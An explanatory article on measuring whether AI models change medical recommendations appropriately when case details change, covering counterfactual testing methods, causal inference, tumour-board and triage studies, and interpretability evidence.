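# Do AI models change their recommendations appropriately when the context changes?

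## What it means for a recommendation to change appropriately

People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which treatment suits a patient or which applicant to interview. The recommendation should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. Researchers test this with counterfactual edits. They change one condition in the text given to a model, try to keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs.

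A dosing question that Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took from a medical licensing exam shows both halves of the requirement. A 35-year-old man who weighs 50 kg arrives at an emergency department short of breath after a ten-hour flight. His doctors suspect a clot in the lungs and start heparin, a drug that slows clotting. The question gives heparin's volume of distribution (roughly, the volume of fluid through which a dose spreads) as 60 mL per kilogram of body weight, and sets a target concentration of 0.5 units per mL. The loading dose, the large first dose that brings the drug up to its target, follows by multiplication:

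60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

If the patient's weight doubles to 100 kg, the dose must double to 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, an open medical model from Google, chose 1,500 units for the original patient and 3,000 for the heavier one. If only the patient's name on the chart changes, the dose must stay at 1,500 units, because the calculation doesn't use the name. The ten-hour flight helps explain why the doctors suspect a clot, but it isn't part of the calculation either, so a fact can matter to the diagnosis without affecting the dose.

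The weight is a relevant condition here, a fact that by the standards of the field should change the recommendation. If a model keeps its recommendation after a relevant condition changes, the error is a missed update, and the heavier man gets half the dose he needs. A model can also make an unwarranted change, altering its recommendation when only an irrelevant condition has changed, so that two patients who differ only in name get different doses.

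### Two tests, and why one number cannot replace them

Each error has a matching test. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced both tests for language software in *Beyond Accuracy*, which shares its main title with the heparin study, as part of a tool called CheckList. They borrowed the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate, so the tester does not need to know the right answer to either. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should leave the answer alone and counts any change as a failure. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the answer in a known direction or to a known value, and the tester counts any other result as a failure.

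One CheckList task asked whether two questions were duplicates. When the researchers replaced the same name in both questions, the answer should have stayed the same, but two research models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, changed it in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. When they replaced the name in only one question, the two were no longer duplicates, but the models failed to recognize this in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. Both models failed more often when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. These rates describe older models, but the method is still in use, and *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapted CheckList's edits to large language models.

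The two tests should be scored separately, not combined into a single flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes after an edit. To see why, suppose that five models each answer 100 heparin questions with a new weight and 100 with a new name.

| Invented model | Answers changed, new weight | Answers changed, new name | Flip rate | Missed updates | Unwarranted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
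| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Always changes | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Changes for weight only | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Changes for names only | 0 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Changes half the time, at random | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The ideal model, the worst possible model and the one that chooses by coin toss all have a flip rate of 50%. The model that never changes its recommendation passes every invariance test, so anyone who ran only those tests would call it perfectly robust. The model that always changes its recommendation passes every naive sensitivity test, which checks only whether the answer changed.

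Even a directional test can be too lenient. The always-changing model may raise its answer from 1,500 units to 6,000 when the weight doubles. That is the right direction, but only a test that requires 3,000 will catch the error. Some of CheckList's directional tests were looser still. One added "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline and required only that the sentiment score not become noticeably more positive, so a model whose score never changes would pass.

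Real data also show that a changed answer is not necessarily a better one. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) changed how it presented questions with reference answers. In one comparison, 11 answers changed: five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy stayed the same, so a tester who checked only accuracy would have missed these changes, while one who only counted changes might have assumed all 11 were harmful.

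Whether a recommendation has changed depends on its content, not on the letter or word used to give it. If a tester relabels option B as option D, a model that moves from B to D has kept its recommendation, so *Labels, Sources and Routes* compares the content of the chosen options and ignores their letters. It is easier to miss when a model repeats the same word but reverses its recommendation. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked models whether using a given tool would be wise, and then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using it would be a mistake. Some models mostly answered No both times. They said Yes to 15–20% of the "wise" questions and, with one exception, to 9–26% of the reversed ones. Because their answers reflected a tendency to say No more than the content of the question, these models look reluctant to use tools when judged by the first wording alone and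 eager when judged by the second alone.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Comparing a model's recommendations before and after an edit to the context assumes that the edit caused any difference. That assumption needs checking, because a language model's output can vary even when the input stays the same.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text that a user or tester supplies. The context is all the text the model takes in when it computes the next token, which can include standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, and the part of the answer already produced. A counterfactual edit can change any part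 of the context.

The picking step usually involves chance, controlled by a setting called temperature. At higher temperatures the system picks less probable tokens more often, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. If a model at some positive temperature answers the heparin question with 1,500 units 80% of the time and 3,000 units 20% of the time, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A tester who ran each prompt once would therefore record a flip rate of about 32% for an edit that had no effect.

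Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this variation. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but to 1,010 when the two 4s are added first. The graphics chips that run language models process many users' prompts together, and the order of operations depends on what else is running. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect in four models by running the same prompts alongside different batches of other questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The model's choice of token is therefore most likely to change when two options are almost equally probable. Since each token affects the next,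 one such change can alter the rest of the response (*M-GATE*, 2026).

Open-ended advice can vary substantially when the same prompt is repeated. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the same patient profiles repeatedly and found that one profile could yield structurally different exercise programmes, though they varied less where the clinical constraints were well defined. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, repeating the unedited prompt changed four answers, while changing the presentation changed 11. A careful tester therefore runs each version several times and checks whether the edit changes the answers more often than repetition does. A stricter comparison is the paraphrase baseline, which measures how much the output changes after a rewording that keeps the meaning.

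### Counterfactuals about the model and about the world

To claim that the new weight changed the dose is to make a causal claim, and the theory of causation separates several kinds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal questions on three levels:

- Association: what does seeing one thing tell us about another? A symptom, for example, makes a disease more likely. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x.
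- Intervention: what happens if someone acts? Will my headache go if I take an aspirin? The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets x and does not merely observe it.
- Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise, given what did happen? I took the aspirin and the headache went; would it have gone anyway? The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that in fact x′ and y′ occurred.

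Information from one level is usually not enough to answer questions at a higher one. A shop cannot work out from sales records alone what would happen if it doubled a price, and researchers cannot rerun a drug trial on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it.

The upper two levels, interventional and counterfactual, are easy to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is worth as much as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won, so the counterfactual effect is $10,000. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the levels blur, because the definition of an intervention already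 contains a "what would happen if". *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) finds that the levels differ in how much one has to know. A diagram of which variables affect which is enough to compute the simpler second-level probabilities from observed data, whereas computing a counterfactual typically requires knowing the full causal laws.

Statisticians often define causal effects in terms of potential outcomes. Each unit u, such as a patient, has one outcome Yₜ(u) that would follow treatment and another, Y꜀(u), that would follow the alternative. The causal effect on that patient is the difference Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial avoids this problem by estimating the average difference across a population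 instead of the effect on each patient.

The heparin case raises two different questions. Would the model have recommended 3,000 units if the chart had said 100 kg? And would this man have recovered faster if his doctor had given him 3,000 units? The second question is about the world, and Holland's problem applies to it in full because the doctor gave only one dose and the other outcome never took place. Courts face this kind of question when they ask whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's action. They have to reason their way to an answer because no one can replay the event.

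Anyone with access to the model can answer the question about it by editing the chart and running the model. Holland uses a light switch to explain when such a procedure is legitimate. Flicking the switch on and off reveals both potential outcomes if the response does not depend on when one tries it and the first try does not affect the next. A language model meets both conditions fairly well when its developer has not updated it between runs and each run starts from a fresh conversation. A service that remembers earlier chats does not meet the second condition.

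A model's answers can vary by chance, and researchers disagree about how to determine what it might have answered to another prompt. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defends the simple view that one should run the model on that prompt, repeatedly if the temperature is above zero, and look at the distribution of answers. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues instead tie the alternative answer to the random draws behind the original one, which requires access to the sampling process that the popular commercial models do not allow. Beckers replies that their method builds in a preference for answers close to the original. This preference helps with some tasks but interferes with counterfactual explanations, which describe how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. For measuring how often a recommendation changes, the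 simple view seems sufficient, because the tester compares two distributions and does not need to reconstruct a particular run.

Some questions about a model remain imprecise even when we can run it. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that "the effect of the patient's sex" could refer to many alternative prompts, because a writer can introduce the patient's sex in many ways and the model may respond to the phrasing. The heparin edit has unusually little of this ambiguity because it only replaces one number with another.

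Asking the model what would happen to the patient does not help either. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey tests that ask models such "what if" questions. They point out that "intervention" in these tests means an action described in a text. The model's answer may be well informed, but nobody has intervened on anything outside the text.

### Where the standard comes from

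Testers can't determine from a flip rate which recommendations should have changed. They need a standard from outside the model, and the source of that standard varies by field.

When a heparin dose is based on weight, the appropriate change can be calculated from the numbers in the question. The dose should rise in proportion to the patient's weight, but if the hospital's protocol sets a maximum, it should stay at that maximum for heavier patients. In medicine more generally, clinical guidelines supply much of the standard for an appropriate change, but they often rest on trials that average over populations, so they may fit a given patient badly. In hiring and lending, the law supplies much of the standard. Many countries forbid employers to consider race or sex, so changing an applicant's race or sex should not change the model's ranking there, whatever correlations the model learned in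 training.

The same edit can matter for one question and not for another. In another case from Purkayastha and colleagues, a 24-year-old man with patchy inflammation of the bowel becomes a 24-year-old woman, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rightly keeps its answer about the most specific biopsy finding. If the question had been about a drug that harms a developing foetus, the patient's sex could have determined the answer. A rule that demographic details must never affect medical advice would therefore cause missed updates.

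When no formula or rule determines the right recommendation, researchers rely on expert judgement. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of advice on how urgently patients need care, uses the majority verdict of a panel of clinicians as its standard. To isolate the effect of style, it keeps only cases where that verdict is the same before and after a stylistic edit. On one task, colourful language still cut the accuracy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models from 78.5% to 67.1%. Because the clinicians' verdict stayed the same, the drop shows that the model made more errors, not just that its answers changed.

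Experts disagree with one another. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings varied far more than the models' ratings. For one patient in a short visit, the median standard deviation was 1.39 among the physicians and 0.55 among the models. Some of that spread may be noise, and some may reflect reasonable differences over what to do first when time is short. When experts disagree this much, a panel's majority is a weak standard, and a model that departs from it has not clearly made a mistake. The models' closer agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they could all be wrong in the same direction.

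## Cancer treatment advice when the patient's chart changes

Hospitals take difficult cancer cases to a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a plan for each patient. Researchers usually test AI cancer advice by measuring how closely it matches the board's plan. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-5, scored 1.42 out of 2 for agreement with the board across 106 cases at a hospital in Hyderabad, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark built on the discussions of real boards, found that the best of 14 models scored 2.78 out of 5.

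Agreement scores don't show how much a model used the individual chart. Many patients with the same cancer get the same standard drugs, so a model that always recommended those drugs would agree with many boards. It would also keep recommending them after a test result had ruled them out. A tester has to change the chart to detect this error.

The Causal Sensitivity Score, a metric from May 2026, tests this on 224 tumour-board cases. It uses 12 edits in five families: flipping a biomarker (a measurable feature of the tumour that guides the choice of drug), recording that an earlier treatment failed, removing a biomarker result, changing whether the patient has had surgery, and changing the cancer's stage. The scoring rules were pre-registered, meaning they were fixed before any model's output was seen. Of the 862 pairings of an edit with a suitable chart, 73 were dropped because the program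 found no text to replace, leaving 789 edited charts. Six models read each edited chart once: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Grok 4.20 from xAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* that GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, so the results describe models that were current that spring.

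### One edit from start to finish

One of the edits concerns HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast cancers. Doctors call a tumour HER2-positive if its cells produce high levels of the protein. About 15–20% of people with breast cancer have HER2-positive tumours, according to Ben-Ari in *Enhertu Improves Survival for Metastatic “HER2-Low” Breast Cancer*. Drugs such as trastuzumab work by attaching to HER2, so they have nothing to attach to if a tumour lacks the protein.

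The model first reads the original chart, in which the tumour is HER2-positive, and recommends a plan. A program then searches the chart for the wording that reports the HER2 result and changes "positive" to "negative". The model reads the edited chart and recommends a plan again. The pre-registered rule requires the new plan to leave out HER2-targeted drugs. Another language model scores the response 1 if the plan changed as the rule requires, 0.5 if it changed partly, and 0 if it did not, which is meant to show that the model missed the update.

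This rule is out of date for one drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan (T-DXd). T-DXd uses trastuzumab to carry a chemotherapy drug into the cell, and the released drug also kills neighbouring cells that have little or no HER2. In a trial of patients whose tumours had low HER2 levels, median survival was 23.4 months on T-DXd and 16.8 months on standard chemotherapy. The FDA approved T-DXd for these "HER2-low" tumours in 2022, and in January 2025 it extended the approval to some tumours with even less HER2 (FDA, 2025). Both approvals cover advanced disease after earlier treatment. Until recently, pathologists classified all these tumours as HER2-negative, as *HER2 testing results, practices, and preferences among pathologists and oncologists* explains.

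"HER2-negative" on a chart may describe a tumour that T-DXd can treat. A model that drops trastuzumab but keeps T-DXd may therefore be giving good advice, yet the rule requires it to drop both drugs. The author wrote the edits and the rules alone, and no independent clinician had vetted them when the results appeared, though an oncologist would probably have caught the problem with this rule.

### What the six models did

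No model came close to full marks, with average scores across all edits ranging from 0.309 for GPT-5.4 to 0.473 for Grok 4.20. The models did best when the chart recorded that an earlier treatment had failed (0.582 to 0.868) and worst when the edit changed the patient's surgical history (0.039 to 0.172). This may be because a failed drug should simply be removed from the plan, while a past operation affects the plan less directly, by changing which drugs a patient needs, when, and for what purpose. Only five charts had edits to the cancer stage, too few to support a conclusion about that type of change.

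The surgery family makes up 306 of the 789 edited charts, so it strongly affects the totals. If the overall score is a plain average over charts, a model that scored 0.172 on surgery and perfectly on everything else would still reach only 0.68. The overall score therefore depends a good deal on whether the surgery edits were fair.

The paper also scores the models' answers to the unedited cases with the Consensus Match Score, a coverage metric that measures how much of the board's plan an answer contains. All six models changed rank between the two metrics. Grok 4.20 ranked last on coverage but first on sensitivity, while GPT-5.4 ranked in the upper middle on coverage but last on sensitivity. The paper calls the two rankings nearly opposite, which is stronger than the data support. The rank correlation is −0.49, where −1 would mean exactly reversed, and about 36% of the possible orderings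 of six models would give a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction (p = 0.36). It is safer to conclude that a good coverage score did not guarantee a good sensitivity score.

The choice of judge also exaggerated how far GPT-5.4 trailed the other models. GPT-5.4 judged the other five, and Claude Opus judged GPT-5.4 so that GPT-5.4 would not grade itself. Opus was the stricter judge. When it graded all six models, the other five scored 4.4 to 6.8 percentage points lower, while GPT-5.4 scored about the same. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the next-lowest model shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7, but the ranking of the six did not change.

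| Model | All edits, two judges | All edits, Opus as only judge | 100 surgery edits, chart supplied | Same 100 edits, model looks up the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 | 0.372 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 | 0.359 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
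| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 | 0.314 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment on 100 surgery edits. The models may have scored poorly on surgery because they overlooked the changed line in a long chart. To test this, the experiment turned each model into an agent, a program that acts in several steps, and let it request the chart section by section, up to eight times, before giving its advice. Five models improved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 20.3 points. GPT-5.4 did not improve, although it requested about as many sections as the others and opened the list of procedures, which contains the surgical history, about as often. Its score was the same in 85 of the 100 cases, higher in nine and lower in six.

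Failure to look up the relevant section can't explain that result. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 read the surgical history but gave it too little weight, or discounted it because it clashed with the rest of the chart.

Another oncology study also found that models don't always recommend what they have worked out. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, the latest from April 2026, on 2,005 decisions drawn from cancer guidelines and published case reports. In 3% to 9% of items, a model stated the correct next step in its reasoning but did not commit to it in its final answer. That share is small, and the study used single questions without edits, so this gap could account for only a few of the failures on surgery.

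### When the edited chart contradicts itself

Edited charts should still describe patients who could exist, but many of those with surgery edits did not. Three annotators with medical training checked a sample of 100 scored answers, 49 of them from the surgery family. At least one annotator flagged 29 of those 49 as medically incoherent. In a typical fault, the program added an operation intended to cure the patient to the chart of someone whose cancer had already spread, when surgeons seldom operate with that aim.

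Suppose a model detects that the operation in such a chart doesn't fit the spread of the disease, advises the doctor to check the record, and leaves the treatment plan unchanged. A human colleague would approve of this response, but the pre-registered rule scores only whether the plan changed in the specified direction. The model therefore scores zero, the same as a model that missed the operation.

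Automated text replacement can produce the same result in less obvious ways. If the program deletes the entry for an operation but a later note still describes the patient as "post-op", the chart still implies that the operation took place. A model that trusts the later note has read the chart sensibly, but it also scores zero. Some replacements may also change the wording but not the medical meaning, in which case the plan should stay the same. The author acknowledges all three faults and describes them as a drawback of pre-registration. The fixed rule prevented anyone from adjusting the scoring to suit the results, but it could not distinguish a failure to update from a justified refusal.

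Zhang and colleagues' test of oncology advice includes 348 items in which a model earns credit for asking for a missing fact, such as the mutation status of a bowel tumour, before choosing a drug.

The paper argues that the result holds without the incoherent charts. Leaving out the 29 flagged rows gave five of the six models a surgery score that was the same or lower. The judge's pooled average score was about 0.10 both across all 49 rows and across the 20 coherent ones. If the models had scored low because they rightly distrusted impossible patients, they should have done better on the coherent charts.

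The reply still rests on only 20 coherent rows, with one to five per model and a single row for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also addresses only one of the three faults, since a chart can describe a medically possible patient and still contain a leftover "post-op". The scores on individual rows were not very reliable either. The judge model and the majority of the annotators gave the same score in 69 of 100 cases, and a second round of annotation is planned to raise agreement on the surgery and biomarker-removal edits. The evidence suggests that these models responded poorly to changes in surgical history, but it is too thin to establish how poorly or to rank the models on this.

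The two planned fixes were to stop adding curative surgery to the charts of patients with metastatic disease and to give half a point to a model that identifies the contradiction and keeps its plan because of it.

Another gap in the design would remain, because all 12 edits are supposed to change the advice and the metric therefore never counts unwarranted changes. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) included a control for this. Models chose which of two patients should receive treatment, then were asked to reconsider after reading another sentence about the patients. In the control runs, that sentence gave only odd or even case numbers, stated that there was no new clinical information, or was left out. The models did not change their answers just because they were asked again. Similar runs on the tumour-board cases would show how much of each model's score reflects a response to the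 particular edit.

### Changing one value in a hospital record

Contradictions are easier to avoid when the record is simple. *MedEinst* (2026) uses cases that list symptoms and medical history in a fixed format, with no narrative notes, so a changed entry has little else to contradict. In one pair, the patient's history changes from a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) to deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), while the long description of symptoms stays the same.

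In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) also edited real notes, changing one value at a time in 1,001 admission notes from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. They changed either a demographic detail or one of six vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure or temperature, and produced 166,731 edited notes. A software tool checked that each edit had changed only its target. The researchers then reviewed the notes by hand and corrected errors in about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted from them.

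The models in this study did not recommend treatment. They predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the stay in intensive care would last. To decide which way a prediction should move, the researchers graded each vital sign from −2 (very low) through 0 (normal) to +2 (very high) and calculated the change in severity:

Δs = |severity after the edit| − |severity before the edit|

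Raising the heart rate from 89 beats per minute (severity 0) to 120 (severity +2) gives Δs = 2. The patient is now sicker, so the predicted risk of death and the predicted length of stay should both rise. The researchers didn't need a judge model because they could read the shift directly from the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers.

Eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two specialised for medicine, received each patient's case both as a full admission note and as a template listing only the variables under study. Their average responses follow.

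| After an edit to a vital sign | Full note | Bare template |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of death moved the expected way | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Predicted outcome (death or survival) flipped | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Predicted length of stay moved the expected way | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Predicted length-of-stay category flipped | 3.4% | 29.0% |

The same change had much less effect inside a full note. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the surrounding information dilutes the vital signs, so models may underweight important changes. That could help explain why models struggle with long tumour-board charts. But a smaller shift can also be correct, because a fast heartbeat is more informative when it is one of nine known facts than when the note also describes the illness that brought the patient in. Since nobody knows how much the estimated risk should change, the test can detect a shift in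 the wrong direction but not one that is too small.

A model's prediction can move in the right direction but barely change. With full notes, Microsoft's Phi-4 moved its prediction of death the expected way in 73.1% of cases, the best result of the eight models. But the prediction flipped in only 0.9% of cases and the average shift in its probabilities rounded to zero, so a doctor would not have noticed the difference. The models were also weak predictors to begin with. From full notes, they chose the right length-of-stay category 29% of the time, while guessing among the four categories would give about 25%. For mortality, they averaged 62% accuracy, but only 7% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 93% of the time.

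Some edited patients were also impossible, even though the text was checked by hand. The researchers drew new values evenly from each severity band, and the lowest bands run from 1 to 40 beats per minute for heart rate and from 1 to 70 for systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure as the heart beats. Because each edit leaves the other values alone, the new systolic figure can fall below the patient's diastolic pressure, the low point between beats, which is physically impossible. The researchers mention that their extreme bands can yield rare values, but they do not remove the impossible cases. Changing several linked values together would avoid these cases, but the edits would no longer isolate one condition.

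### Suppressing a diagnosis inside the model

If a model's advice stays the same after the chart is edited, the advice alone doesn't show whether the new fact failed to register or registered without changing the recommendation. To find out, researchers can look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

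The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. The model had to choose the one other symptom the doctor should ask about, and its most probable answer was visual disturbances. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight, but the woman's symptoms suggest it, so the question is sensible.

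The researchers had trained a second network to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Several features for preeclampsia were active. Pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by features for high blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn raised the activation of features for further symptoms of the condition, including visual problems. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active, which was weaker evidence for an alternative diagnosis.

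This map came from the second network, which only approximates the original, so the researchers tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed the preeclampsia features and left the prompt unchanged. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the model's most probable question changed to whether the patient had a decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. In Pearl's terms, the researchers intervened on a variable inside the model. This is good evidence that, for this prompt, an internal representation of the diagnosis helped determine the advice and was not just a by-product of reading about a pregnant patient.

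Lindsey and colleagues present the result as a single case study with textbook symptoms, and say it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without human experts. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outside users of their commercial models. An outsider therefore could not use it to find out why GPT-5.4 kept its plan after reading a new surgical history.

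## Emergency advice when a relative plays down the symptoms

The edits to tumour-board charts changed facts about the patient. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice may also pass on another person's opinion, such as a husband's view that the chest pain is only indigestion. That remark adds no symptom or test result, so it is less obvious whether it should affect the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether such remarks affected the advice from ChatGPT Health, a health service inside ChatGPT. OpenAI launched the service on 7 January 2026, two days before the testing began.

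The study was about triage, the decision about how soon a patient needs care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). It under-triaged a patient if it chose a less urgent level than the case required, and over-triaged if it chose a more urgent one.

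The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 clinical domains, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to set the correct level for each of the 60 resulting vignettes (short case descriptions), and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Half the vignettes had a single correct level, while the other half were borderline cases where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

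### How a factorial design separates four factors

Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 versions, covering every combination of four factors: whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the patient was Black or of unstated race, whether a relative or friend had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport. The team sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

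This is a factorial design, in which every combination of the factors occurs. To find the effect of the relative's remark, the researchers compared the versions that contain it with the versions that don't. Both groups have the same vignettes and the same number of women, Black patients, and people without insurance or transport, so none of these can explain a difference. Every response counts towards all four comparisons, so each comparison is between two groups of 480. If the team had changed one factor at a time from a common starting point, the 960 messages would have given five groups of 192.

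In the message template, patients introduced themselves with "I'm a", followed by their age, "Black" if it applied, and "man" or "woman". The template never described anyone as white, so the race comparison is between patients who say they are Black and patients who don't mention race.

The figure of 960 also overstates the amount of evidence. The 16 versions of a vignette share almost all their clinical content, and one of the journal's reviewers objected that a system whose answers rarely vary across them has not faced 960 separate tests. The statistical analysis allows for this by giving each case its own baseline.

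### What the remark changed

For borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often the advice differed from the advice for a reference version of the case, in which the patient was a man of unstated race, with no remark from a relative and no barrier to care. For clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency department, they counted under-triage, meaning advice that was less urgent than the case required.

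| Factor present | Clear cases under-triaged, without and with the factor | Borderline cases shifted, without and with the factor | Odds ratio for a shift (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative or friend plays down symptoms | 20 and 15 of 112 | 8 and 32 of 240 | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |
| Barrier to care | 19 and 16 of 112 | 17 and 23 of 240 | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| Patient is Black | 16 and 19 of 112 | 23 and 17 of 240 | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
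| Patient is a woman | 16 and 19 of 112 | 18 and 22 of 240 | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |

The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the remark, the advice changed in 8 borderline responses and stayed the same in 232, so the odds of a change were 8/232, or 0.034. With the remark, they were 32/208, or 0.154. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a pooled odds ratio of about 4.5. The published ratio, 11.7, is larger because it compares versions of the same vignette. Many vignettes probably got the same answer in every version, which lowers the pooled ratio more than the within-vignette one. The advice changed in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it, so a change was four times as likely, not 11.7 times.

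The remark clearly made the advice less stable, but the data don't establish that it made the advice less urgent. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the majority of shifts were towards less urgent care, though their reply to the reviewers gives the count as 21 of 40. Those 40 include eight shifts that occurred without a remark, so at least 11 of the 32 that occurred with one must have been towards more urgent care.

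The relative's remark also rarely made the advice unsafe. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lower of the two acceptable levels. In the clear cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a relative's opinion has little effect when the clinical signs are strong but can change the advice in a borderline case.

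None of the other three factors had a statistically significant effect, but this doesn't show that they had no effect. For under-triage of Black patients in clear cases, the odds ratio was 1.96 with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times as high. Ramaswamy and colleagues concede that this doesn't rule out a clinically important disadvantage, and other studies have found demographic effects in general-purpose models.

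### Where the figure of 52% comes from

The study became known for a different result. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, reported that the chatbot failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of cases where clinicians thought they should go. This figure measures the chatbot's accuracy, not how its advice changed after an edit. It represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack, and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

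Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide suggested that the lungs were starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often mentioned the warning signs in its explanation, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

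When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook cases: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the old and new cases would cut the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the service misses real emergencies, because the rate depends heavily on which illnesses the tester includes.

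Over-triage was also common. In clear cases that were safe to monitor at home, Ramaswamy and colleagues found it in 95.3% of responses when the patient gave only symptoms and in 34.4% when the message included test results and examination findings. That drop is sensible, since normal results are a reason to worry less. With DKA, however, adding laboratory values that confirmed the diagnosis made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but missed it in 5 of 16 when the message included those values. Its explanations described the DKA as early or mild and cited the patient's stable vital signs.

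### Crisis messages that appear and disappear

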